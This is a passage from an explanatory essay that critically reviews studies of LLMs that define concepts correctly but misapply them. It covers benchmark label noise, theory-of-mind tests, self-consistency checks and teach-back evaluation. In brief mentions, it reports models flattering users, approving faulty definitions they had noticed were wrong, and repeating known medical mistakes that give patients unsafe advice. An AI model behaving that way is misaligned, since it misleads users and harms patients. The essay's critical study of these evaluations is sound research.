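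The labels may also be wrong, especially for the Reddit posts, which came from a forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one post, a 19-year-old worries about a girlfriend who is very private and guards her phone. Reasonable experts could disagree about whether the writer shows naive cynicism, which means assuming that other people are more selfish than oneself. Three psychologists labelled each case and the majority decided, but three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, even if everyone guesses. If each psychologist was right 80% of the time and they erred independently, the majority would still be wrong in about 10% of cases, and a perfect model would be marked wrong on all of them. The paper doesn't report how often the psychologists agreed.

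DeepSeek-R1 was the only reasoning model of the seven, meaning that it generates a long chain of working before it answers. It misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the psychological ones. It may simply have been worse at psychology, but the gap could also arise because anyone can calculate the right answers for the games, which isn't possible for the Reddit posts.

Even some of the game theory items may be flawed. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL, failed every generation task in game theory that counted towards their rates, although Gemini classified 82% of games correctly. One concept was iterated dominance, in which players repeatedly remove strategies that are worse than another. The prompt asked for a game whose table starts at one size and ends at another, with the dimensions drawn from 1 to 9. Removing strategies can only shrink a table, so if the program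 drew the dimensions independently, about 69% of these prompts would have been impossible. The paper doesn't mention a rule against impossible prompts, though there may have been one. Iterated dominance is also only one of the nine game theory concepts.

The paper's authors marked the definitions themselves because, they say, some concepts required specialized knowledge. That's a fair reason, but lenient marking would favour their hypothesis. If they passed an incomplete definition, the model's later mistake might be an ordinary misunderstanding that stricter marking would have caught. Independent markers who didn't know how the models had done on the other tasks would have been better.

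However, 94.2% of definitions passed the screening, so the potemkin rate is almost the same as the ordinary error rate. For generation, where each definition was paired with one task, the ordinary error rate must have been between 38% and 43%, however the models did on concepts they had defined wrongly. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these models often failed to apply concepts they could define, but much weaker evidence that their failures were unlike human ones.

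### Does a longer exam fix the problem?

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* simulates larger keystones by adding $k$ correct classifications to the definition. It counts a model as understanding a concept only if the model then gets ten more classifications right. The share that did so rose from 0.19 with no classifications in the keystone to 0.40 with four.

Requiring ten correct answers out of ten is a harsh standard. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right passes with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. To pass half the time, it would need about 93% accuracy. If every question were equally hard, a pass rate of 0.19 would correspond to 85% accuracy, and 0.40 to 91%. On that assumption, the model made about 40% fewer mistakes in cases where it had made four correct classifications.

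The rise also shows that the extra questions were informative. If a model had the same chance of being right on every concept, getting four questions right wouldn't help predict how it would do on the next ten, and the pass rate wouldn't change. The pass rate doubled because models were more reliable on some concepts than on others, and the four questions helped identify which. This supports adding application questions to an exam, although four were clearly not enough to guarantee reliable performance.

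The exact figures deserve some caution. The benchmark has only ten classification examples for each literary and game theory concept, but a keystone with four classifications followed by ten more would need 14, so the simulation must have reused examples or estimated some of the results.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

None of the studies below reran the potemkin benchmark, so the best evidence on newer models comes from related tasks. Several of the studies concern theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote two-sentence stories with the help of language models and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say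 whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether this was reasonable.

The first question asks what Mary knows, and the other two require the model to use the answer. This isn't quite the same as defining a concept and applying it, because the first question is already about a particular case. That should make the gap smaller, since the model has less to work out. A later version of the study included GPT-5. Some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

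| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Guessing would score 50% on every question. Reasoning models generally did better on the last two, but GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview.

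Thinking for longer helps only if the model thinks about the right thing. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the snake was dangerous and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It never considered that the neighbour couldn't see the snake. When Gu and colleagues instead reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knew, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% at predicting behaviour, and from 24.9% to 84.1% at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable. On the judgement question, the reminder raised Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy only from 10.0% to 25.8%.

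The design has a weakness that could exaggerate the gap. In every story the character is unaware of the problem, and the behaviour in the last question is always reasonable. A model that answered "no" to every yes-or-no question would score 100% on awareness and 0% on reasonableness without understanding any of the stories. The smallest models show signs of this. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%. A habit of answering "no" can't explain the errors about what a character will do, because those questions offer a choice between two actions. Still, a better test would include stories in which the character knows about the problem.

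*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss 20B, on SimpleToM and three other benchmarks. It measured the gap as accuracy on questions about mental states minus accuracy on questions that require using that information. The gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points on SimpleToM, but only from −0.8 to 8.5 points on OpenToM. On DynToM, which follows beliefs as they change over time, Qwen did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. A large gap on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model has a large gap in general.

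The size of the gap depends on the procedure, even on the same benchmark. Saxena and colleagues found the 71.9-point gap for Llama 3.1 8B, but the scores Gu and colleagues report for the same model imply a gap of about 42 points. Saxena and colleagues scored the model by the probability it assigned to each possible answer, which may explain part of the difference.

Saxena and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked an ability or failed to use it. A reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, and a small amount of extra training on a related example raised it further, to 69.7%. Showing the model an answered example, with no extra training, raised it to 66.0%. But the same example lowered its accuracy in judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. They conclude that part of the gap can be closed, but note that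 this doesn't prove the model had all the necessary knowledge to begin with.

A model may also be able to use a concept that it can't explain well. Riemer et al. (2025), in *Position*, distinguish "literal" theory of mind, roughly predicting what a partner will do, from "functional" theory of mind, adapting to that partner. They argue that strength in either one doesn't imply strength in the other.

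### Newer models, and reasoning switched on

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 newer models 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday life, and a judge model scored each response from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. Every model scored higher on comprehending a situation than on reasoning about what it permitted. The average drop was 24%, but it was 12–13% for Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models, and only 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 4.41 on comprehension and 4.17 on reasoning. The gap shrinks as models improve. It is hard to say whether the remaining 5% is a failure to apply knowledge, because the judge model may just score reasoning more strictly than comprehension.

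*Judging Is Not Enumerating* avoids judge models by using tasks with answers that a program can calculate. In one, a model sees 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judges the words one at a time or lists all the words that fit. Both tasks use the same rule, and the prompt states it, so a model that does well on one and badly on the other isn't missing the rule. These are the $F_1$ scores, where 1 is perfect:

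| Model | Reasoning | Judging each word | Listing the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | off | 0.932 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.1 | on | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 0.961 | 0.881 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | on | 0.999 | 0.964 |

The gap nearly disappeared when reasoning was on, even at a low setting, probably because the model can work through the words one by one before it writes the list.

Reasoning helped less reliably on a harder task, in which a model reads a description of what a program should do and writes tests that accept correct programs and reject faulty ones. No short rule generates the right tests, so the model can't just apply one case by case. With reasoning off, both models were much better at judging programs than at writing tests, with a gap of 0.274 for Opus and 0.309 for GPT-5.1. Reasoning cut the gap to 0.096 for Opus. For GPT-5.1, the gap was 0.441 with reasoning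 on, but the uncertainty was too large to conclude that reasoning widened it.

*Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) gave two reasoning models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, a database and the full code of the rules its data had to obey, then asked whether particular states of the database were legal. The models often caught illegal states, but they also rejected legal ones, so a high score on the illegal states alone would have been very misleading. Kimi accepted only 2 of the 42 legal states for which it gave an answer.

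These results make it hard to argue that only models from 2024 had a gap between explaining a concept and applying it. But they give no reason to assume that current models would get close to 40% of the potemkin benchmark's tasks wrong. Reasoning should help a lot with a concept like strict dominance, where a model can check each column of a table in turn. Someone should rerun the benchmark on current models.

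### Why a model fails to apply a concept

A wrong answer after a correct definition can have several causes. The test question may be flawed. The model may have made a slip, as people do in arithmetic. It may have failed to use knowledge it had, as GPT-4o apparently did with the snake. Or it may have lacked knowledge that the definition doesn't contain, such as how many syllables a word has.

Researchers have found examples of most of these. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested 11 models on scenarios governed by several rules. In some answers, the models left out a necessary rule, applied an exception where it didn't hold, or applied each rule correctly but then lost an intermediate conclusion that a later rule depended on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct procedure for solving a problem but makes mistakes carrying it out. The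 mistakes tend to appear when variables change value between steps, and having a separate program run the procedure avoids them.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* isolates this kind of failure by having small models write the rule for the word lists as a short program, then running the program. Qwen 2.5 3B's programs scored 0.999, but the model scored only 0.259 when it listed the words itself, so it could express the rule almost perfectly but not carry it out.

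An evaluator can do the same with dominance by asking for a program that checks any payoff table. If the program is right about tables that the model misjudged, the model can produce the right rule but fails to apply it. If the program compares payoffs with "at least as high as" where it should use "higher than", the misunderstanding is visible in the code. But programs for strict dominance are common in training data, so the model may have memorised one. The invented concept from earlier, a strategy that must win by at least 2 points, suits this test better.

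The causes call for different follow-up tests:

| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bad item | A program or independent experts answer it without seeing the key | They reject the key, or disagree with one another |
| Slip in execution | The model answers again in several fresh conversations, then writes a program for the task | Its answers vary, and the program is right |
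| Knowledge not used | The evaluator puts the model's own definition or earlier answer above the item | The error disappears |
| Missing knowledge | The evaluator asks separately for each fact the task requires, then supplies those the model gets wrong | The model fails on a fact, and supplying it removes the error |

The ABAB poem shows why the separate questions are useful. If GPT-4o had answered that "soft" rhymes with "out", that would have shown a lack of knowledge about rhymes. But when asked, it correctly answered that they don't rhyme. It could therefore give both the definition and the relevant fact, and still wrote the wrong word in the poem.

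Reminders can give away the answer. Telling a model that Mary doesn't know about the mould also hints that her knowledge matters, which is part of what the question tests. When testing dominance, the evaluator should put the same definition above games that have a strictly dominant strategy and games that don't, so that a model can't do well just by saying "no" more often.

Suppose a model defines strict dominance correctly but misjudges 12 of 40 games. The evaluator checks the games with a program and finds that the answer key is wrong for two of the 12. When asked again in several fresh conversations, the model usually gets another six right, so those errors were probably slips. The last four games all contain ties, and the model gets them wrong nearly every time. Putting its own definition above the games doesn't help. When the evaluator adds that a tie against any choice by the other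 player rules out strict dominance, the model gets all four right. The original error rate was 30%, but only four games, or 10%, reveal a misunderstanding of the concept, and it is the same misunderstanding in all four.

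## Checking whether the model agrees with itself

The evaluator needed correct answers to sort out the errors on those 40 games. An easier check compares the model only with itself. The evaluator asks the model for something with a particular property, then shows the answer to the same model in a fresh conversation and asks whether the answer has that property. The model's generator-evaluator consistency is the rate at which the two steps agree.

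### How the check works

For strict dominance, the procedure could be:

1. The evaluator decides at random whether to request a game in which Up is strictly dominant or one in which it isn't.
2. The model writes the game.
3. The evaluator removes everything except the payoff table, so that nothing reveals what the request was.
4. In a new conversation, the same model sees the table and says whether Up is strictly dominant.
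5. The model scores 1 if its answer matches the request, and 0 if it doesn't.

We can check whether a model agrees with itself without solving the problem, because a model asked for a correct answer should then accept that answer as correct. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives a short example. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Even without doing the addition, we can tell that one of those answers must be wrong because they contradict each other.

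This check can reveal mistakes, but it can't confirm that the model is right. Up either is or isn't strictly dominant in a given game, so a model that writes a game as an example of Up being strictly dominant and then rejects it has made at least one mistake. If it accepts the game, it may have been right both times or wrong both times. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables can give consistent verdicts that are all wrong. They will write 5-8-5 poems and approve them, and if asked for a poem that isn't a haiku, they might write a 5-7-5 poem and later reject it.

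Agreement is stronger evidence that a model understands a concept when mistakes in the two steps are independent. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it writes a game and 90% of the time when it judges one. If the mistakes are independent, it is right both times in 81% of cases and wrong both times in 1%, so about 99% of the games on which the two steps agree are what the evaluator asked for. But if all the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that affects both steps, the two steps always agree and 10% of the games are still wrong. The check is therefore much better at catching slips, which are often independent, than the misunderstandings an evaluator most wants to find, which usually aren't.

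Also, a contradiction proves a mistake only if the question has a definite answer. If a model gives two different verdicts on whether a post shows naive cynicism, the post may just be borderline. But models contradict themselves on clear-cut questions too. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent* (2025) tested models on tasks such as comparing points on a line and reasoning about family trees. Smaller models were highly inconsistent, and even DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini were not fully consistent.

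### Correcting for chance, and for saying yes

A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will agree with itself half the time. Chance correction rescales the score so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. If $p$ is the observed agreement and $p_0$ is the agreement expected from guessing, the corrected score is

$$\frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

On a yes-or-no test, 80% agreement becomes $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. On a question with five options, guessing would succeed only 20% of the time, so 80% agreement becomes 0.75. A score below 0 means the model agreed with itself less often than guessing would have. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports the same information by doubling the rate of disagreement, so 80% agreement becomes an "incoherence" of 0.4.

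The correction accounts for guessing but not for a model's preference for one answer. If the evaluator requests only true examples, a model that says "yes" to everything gets 100% agreement and still scores a perfect 1 after correction. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues dealt with this by adding randomness. In some tasks they randomly asked for a correct or an incorrect answer. In others they showed the model its own text and another text in random order, and asked which had the property. In mid-2023, GPT-4 agreed with itself 76% of the time. Its agreement was 95% on general knowledge but only 52% when it had to write in line with a persona's beliefs on a topic that conflicted with them.

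Models say "yes" for reasons other than a tendency to agree with the user. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions with deliberate faults. For example, one faulty definition said that a standby element takes over when a failure occurs, leaving out "in a primary element". The paper suggests that models miss such omissions because they know enough to fill in the missing words. In 78 cases, both of the reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one of the other models rejected. Sometimes a model noticed the problem while reasoning and accepted the definition anyway. A model checking its own chapter could easily accept faults in the same way.

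### Models that reject their own examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* used this kind of check to find out why models misapply concepts they can define. A model might have a consistent but slightly wrong idea of the concept, or several conflicting ideas. Nine models each wrote five true and five false examples for each of the 32 concepts, then judged them in separate queries. Because half the examples were meant to be false, always saying "yes" would score no better than guessing.

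Incoherence ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.03 for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Without the doubling, GPT-4o disagreed with itself on about 32% of its examples, and o3-mini on about 1.5%. The worst result was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in game theory, where it disagreed with itself slightly more than half the time.

The paper concludes that models have conflicting ideas of the same concept. This is possible, but a model could also write a bad example by accident and then correctly reject it, as GPT-4o did with its ABAB poem. GPT-4o also disagreed with itself on 44% of its own games, but misclassified only about a quarter of the games that the economics students wrote. Unless its own games were harder to judge, many of them were probably bad examples too.

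In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Eshuijs et al. (2026) suggest another reading of the rhyme example, in which the model may have each of the relevant abilities, but they aren't integrated the way they usually are in people. They add that behaviour alone can't show whether the necessary circuitry is absent, unused, misapplied, or overridden. For games, the evaluator can at least run a program to find out which went wrong, the writing or the judging.

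Reasoning models had low incoherence scores. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with itself about 2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. This fits the idea that slips cause much of the incoherence, because a model that works through its example before answering has a chance to correct it.

But DeepSeek-R1's results also show that a good score can prove little. The model never disagreed with itself about its own examples of psychological biases, yet it misclassified 41% of the Reddit posts. Some of the labels on those posts are doubtful, and the model's examples were probably clearer than real posts. The second problem is a weakness of the method, because a model that makes up its own cases can avoid hard ones, as in the generation task. *RankAlign* (2025) argues that a model's writing and judging should agree across all candidate answers, including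 those it didn't produce. To test dominance, the evaluator should therefore include games written by other people, several of them with ties.

### When a model grades its own answers

The paper's other automated procedure is meant to work for any subject:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, the benchmark on which MMLU-Pro is based. The procedure continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five more questions that test the same concept.
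3. It answers each one, then alters the answer to introduce a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, it grades the original and the altered answers.
5. The procedure counts a potemkin whenever the model rejects an original answer or accepts an altered one.

The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, which the paper describes as a lower bound. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, undoes the doubling and gets 31%. Some of the results without doubling:

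| Model | Disagreed with itself about its examples | Disagreed with itself about its answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 1.5% | 33% |
| All nine models | 11% | 31% |

The argument for a lower bound is that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, so the model misunderstood something. The procedure also misses every wrong answer that the model accepts, so the true rate of misunderstanding should be at least as high as the measured one.

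For the original answers, the argument shows that the model made a mistake, but not that the mistake was about the concept. In the paper's example, the model must say how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answers "third cousins" and then rejects that answer, so the mistake was in the grading. In other cases, the question may be ambiguous or the answer may contain an arithmetic error. The grader is also instructed to accept an answer only if it is "completely correct", including the reasoning, so a strict grader might reject a good answer for one imprecise phrase.

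The argument is weaker for the altered answers, because a model asked for a wrong answer may write a right one. Suppose it first answers "second cousins", which is wrong, and then, when asked to introduce an error, changes this to "third cousins", which is correct. A grader that works out the family tree will reject the original and accept the altered version. Both grades are right, but the procedure counts two potemkins. If the grader shared the model's original misconception, it would accept "second cousins" and reject "third cousins", and the procedure would count none.

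An alteration meant to make an answer wrong can also leave it correct. Suppose Up has payoffs of 3 and 2, Down has payoffs of 1 and 0, and an answer says Up is strictly dominant because its payoff is always higher than Down's. If the model changes "higher" to "2 higher", the answer is still true and the grader is right to accept it. The model has failed to write a wrong answer, but it hasn't shown any misunderstanding of dominance. So even 31% isn't strictly a lower bound on misunderstanding. The 62% figure isn't a lower bound on how often models went wrong either, because it has been doubled.

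A tendency to give the same grade every time could also explain some of the highest rates. A grader that accepts everything, or rejects everything, will be wrong on half the answers and so get a potemkin rate of 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with itself on 43% of its answers but only 4.5% of its examples. It seems more likely that the model gave nearly every answer the same grade than that it misunderstood most of the concepts. Separate error rates for original and altered answers would settle this, but the published results combine them.

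The LessWrong critique raises the question of why reasoning made models more coherent about their examples without improving their grading. Reasoning models may look harder for faults and, under such strict instructions, reject more good answers. Either way, the two procedures don't seem to measure the same thing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the least coherent of the nine models about their examples, but had two of the three lowest rates of disagreement about their answers.

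### Twelve checks on newer models

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the method to twelve tests in three families.

| Family | Tests | What the model does in one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Changed multiple-choice questions | 2 | Rewrites a question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers it |
| Reasons | 4 | Writes a correct answer with faulty reasoning, then judges whether the reasoning is faulty |
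| Examples and properties | 6 | Lists examples of a concept, then judges whether they all belong |

The tests covered ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large. Their developers have since released better models. A model named the concept that each question from five benchmarks relied on, which produced 491 concepts. Each model had about 33 instances of each test (3,951 in total), so the individual scores are imprecise. A multiple-choice question counted towards a model's consistency only if the model answered it correctly.

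After chance correction, average agreement was 0.89 when models judged their own single examples and 0.60 when they judged their own lists of examples (80% before correction, as in the calculation above). The lowest average was −0.08, on a test where the model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to recognise that the reasoning is incomplete. The results were fairly stable. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 instances five times each, 92% of the outcomes matched the most common outcome for their instance.

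The main problem is that "yes" is the consistent answer in all ten of the yes-or-no tests. Even when the model has written a non-example, the question is whether the text is "an invalid example". A model that said "yes" to all ten and guessed on the two multiple-choice tests would average 0.83, above the 0.66 that real models averaged in the medical part of the study. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to agree. They could have worded half the questions so that "no" was the consistent answer.

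A tendency to say "yes" may explain GPT-4o's results. It was the least coherent model in the earlier experiment, where always saying "yes" earned no credit, but it scored almost perfectly on several of the new tests. Differences in the concepts and prompts could also explain the change.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have leaned the other way, toward rejecting its own answers. When asked to attach at least one false attribute to an example, it rejected the result every time. But it also rejected 61% of its lists of attributes that were supposed to be true, and about three-quarters of its lists of examples. The consistency score alone doesn't show whether it made many mistakes in its lists or judged them too harshly.

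The test of incomplete reasoning has another problem. In the prompt's example, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the reasoning given is that only 11 is not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this incomplete because it doesn't rule out other divisors, such as 5. But every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, so the reasoning is sufficient. A model that imitated the example and then correctly judged its reasoning sufficient would be marked inconsistent.

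### Do more consistent models make more mistakes?

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared consistency with the tendency to make known medical mistakes. In one, a patient takes ibuprofen, and a model playing a doctor proposes an antidepressant and says there are no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding in the gut.

The analysis covers 49 medical concepts. For each pair of a model and a concept, it uses three quantities:

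- $Y$ is the share of known mistakes involving the concept that the model repeats. A mistake that involves several concepts counts only partly towards each.
- $A$ is the model's accuracy on ordinary exam questions about the concept, which averaged 90%.
- $C$ is the model's consistency, averaged over the twelve tests.

If $\hat{Y}$ is the share of mistakes that the analysis predicts, the assumed relationship is

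$$\ln\frac{\hat{Y}}{1-\hat{Y}} = a + bA + kC.$$

Taking the logarithm of the odds on the left keeps the predicted share between 0 and 1. A positive $k$ means that, at the same exam accuracy, more consistent models repeat more mistakes. The estimated $k$ was 1.116, so if a model repeats 70% of the mistakes, raising its consistency by 0.2, roughly one standard deviation, would raise the predicted share to about 74%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want consistent models for systems that review their own work.

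#### What the estimate rests on

The analysis has 440 pairs, but they aren't 440 independent pieces of evidence, because many come from the same model. A comparison between models has only as many data points as there are models. There seem to have been nine, because the researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro according to an appendix, although another passage gives the number as ten.

The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were really none. It is below one in a million if the calculation allows only for similarities between results on the same concept, and 0.036 if it also allows for similarities between results from the same model. Even 0.036 is probably too low, because the method is unreliable with so few models. A common adjustment, using a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, would give about 0.07.

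The link also disappears when the analysis compares each model only with itself. The coefficient falls to 0.147, with a p-value of 0.66, so knowing that a model is more consistent about seizures than about asthma doesn't help predict which of the two it will make more mistakes about. A link could still exist, because the measurements for single concepts are very noisy. The spread of the published scores suggests that each test ran about once per pair. If the twelve results for a pair were independent, running each test only once would by itself give their average a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the actual figure was 0.21.

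The remaining difference is between nine models that also differ in age, developer, general ability and tendency to answer "yes". Any of these other differences could explain why the more consistent models repeated more mistakes.

The link between consistency and medical mistakes depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.24. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that the test mirrors a common medical mistake, giving roughly the right advice but omitting a warning. But a model that approves its own incomplete reasoning counts as inconsistent on this test, so the parallel would suggest that inconsistent models make more medical mistakes. The study found the opposite. A better explanation may be that weaker models write reasoning with obvious gaps that are easy to recognise later, while stronger models find it hard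 to leave out anything important. Weaker models would then seem more consistent and also make more medical mistakes. A tendency to say "yes" would also raise scores on this test.

#### How the mistakes were chosen

The mistakes come from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had models play doctor and patient, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out the doctor's mistakes and write a short scenario to provoke each one. They kept a scenario only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake. When neither did, they could make the scenario harder and try again. After this filtering, 3,390 of 7,010 mistakes remained. Medical experts reviewed 299 of these and confirmed 215, including a few duplicates.

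The experts' review makes it likely that these are real mistakes, but they aren't a fair sample. Every scenario was included because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or both failed it, which makes these two models look worse than a neutral set of scenarios would. On the final set, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided the mistake only 20% of the time and GPT-5 44%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2. Both models are also in the consistency analysis. It covers nine models, so lower scores for two of them could noticeably strengthen or weaken the link, and the published figures don't show which happened.

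The study is therefore weak evidence that more consistent models make more mistakes, but better evidence that consistency doesn't reliably mean fewer mistakes. To test the dilemma properly, researchers would need many more models, mistakes chosen without looking at how any of those models performed, and tests in which "no" is the consistent answer half the time.

### Training a model on the check

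Developers can also train a model to agree with itself, as Li, Shrivastava and colleagues did with Alpaca-30B, a small model from 2023. They collected its answers and its judgements of them, trained it on only the pairs that agreed, and repeated the process. Over three rounds, average consistency rose from 65% to 94%. The model's answers and judgements also became more accurate on average, although nobody had told it which answers were correct. Agreement evidently carried some information about correctness, since on general-knowledge questions the pairs that agreed had been right more often than those that didn't.

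The results differed on one arithmetic task, in which the model received an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and had to change exactly one number on the left to reach a new total, such as 52. Consistency rose from 71% to 97%. Accuracy rose from 44% to 63% after the first round but fell back to 48% by the third.

One possible reason is that the prompts asked the model to judge only whether the sum was right, not whether the answer had changed just one number. Changing the 4 to a 1 is correct, since 19 + 33 = 52. But 4 × 4 + 3 × 12 also equals 52, so the model would be right to approve that sum even though the answer changes two numbers. Training on agreement could then reward answers that break the rule.

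Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, want developers to train models directly for consistency. Standard training treats each response separately, and they see flattery, factual inconsistency and failures of reasoning as forms of the same problem. Training for consistency may well produce better models, but it would make the check less useful to an evaluator, because high agreement might then result from that training. A contradiction would still prove that something was wrong, but there would be fewer to find, and misunderstandings that affect both steps could remain.

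Training a model only on answers it agrees with could even strengthen its mistakes. Suppose a model believes that haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern but occasionally writes a 5-7-5 poem by accident. When it checks its own poems, it will approve the 5-8-5 ones and reject the correct one, so it will be trained only on the incorrect poems. Only an outside check, such as a person counting the syllables, would reveal the problem.

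## Having the model teach a learner or explain back what it was taught

Whenever someone else tries to learn from a lesson, they also test it. If the lesson leaves out what happens when two strategies tie, for example, the learner will probably get games with ties wrong. An evaluator can make the model the learner and ask it to explain back what it was taught, which is called teach-back. The evaluator can also make the model the teacher and score it by student gain, the rise in the learner's test score.

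### Teaching the model an invented concept

Teach-back is most useful with an invented concept, such as the strategy from earlier that must beat every other by at least 2 points, whatever the other players do. Suppose the evaluator calls such a strategy "wide". Stating this definition and asking for it back would test very little, since the model could just reword it. It is better to show the model some labelled games and let it work out the rule. In this table, each pair of numbers gives the payoffs against Left and Right:

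| Game | Up pays | Down pays | Is Up wide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 4 | 3 and 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 and 4 | 4 and 1 | No |
| 3 | 9 and 4 | 3 and 3 | No |

Up is strictly dominant in all three games, so a model that uses the familiar concept instead will get games 2 and 3 wrong. Game 3 also rules out the idea that only the total lead matters, because Up's total lead is 7 points there and only 5 in game 1. The model then explains what "wide" means, and the evaluator checks the explanation and tests the model on new games.

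These examples don't show whether a lead of 1.5 is enough, because "at least 2" and "more than 1" give the same result for every whole number. If the model gets that case wrong, the error is due to a gap in the lesson.

Few studies have tested language models this way. The closest is *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), which teaches models an invented word for a concept and then asks them open-ended questions about what the word means. In one experiment, the prompt introduces the word "~foo" and gives ten examples of answers that use the concept, so the model has to infer the definition. But an invented word can name a familiar concept, such as "brief", in which case the model only has to match the word to something it already knows.

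*Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a related test for familiar concepts. A model explains a concept, then tries to name it from the explanation alone, and the probability it gives to the right name serves as a familiarity score. This requires no answer key, but it doesn't catch much. A model that described a haiku as a Japanese poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables would almost certainly still get back to "haiku". (The term itself can also mislead. In *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (2023), "Teach-Back" is a way of training a teacher model on its student's explanations, not a test.)

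Even a well-designed teach-back has a narrower scope than the rest of the exam, because it only tests whether a model can pick up a concept during a conversation. A model could learn "wide" perfectly and still misunderstand concepts it encountered in training.

### Measuring the gain

The evaluator can also give the model's explanation of "wide" to a second model that hasn't seen the examples. If the second model can then sort new games correctly, the explanation probably contained what the second model needed. The evaluator then needs a way to score the first model as a teacher.

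The simplest score, the student's accuracy after the lesson minus its accuracy before, can overstate the effect of the teaching, because a student can improve without learning anything from the teacher. Suppose a student gets 40% of the questions right with no help, 45% after seeing a list of the topics, and 52% after a full lesson on those topics. The total rise is 12 points, but 5 of them came from the list, which may only have prompted the student to use what it had already learned, so the teaching accounts for 7 points.

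Those 7 points could also be partly luck. On a test of 166 questions, the size of one benchmark described below, they amount to about 12 questions. Suppose that, compared with the list, the lesson turned 24 wrong answers into right ones and 12 right answers into wrong ones. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{24 + 12 - 12^2/166}}{166} \approx 3.6 \text{ percentage points},$$

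and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 14 points. To narrow it to 2 points either way, the evaluator would need about 2,000 questions.

### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

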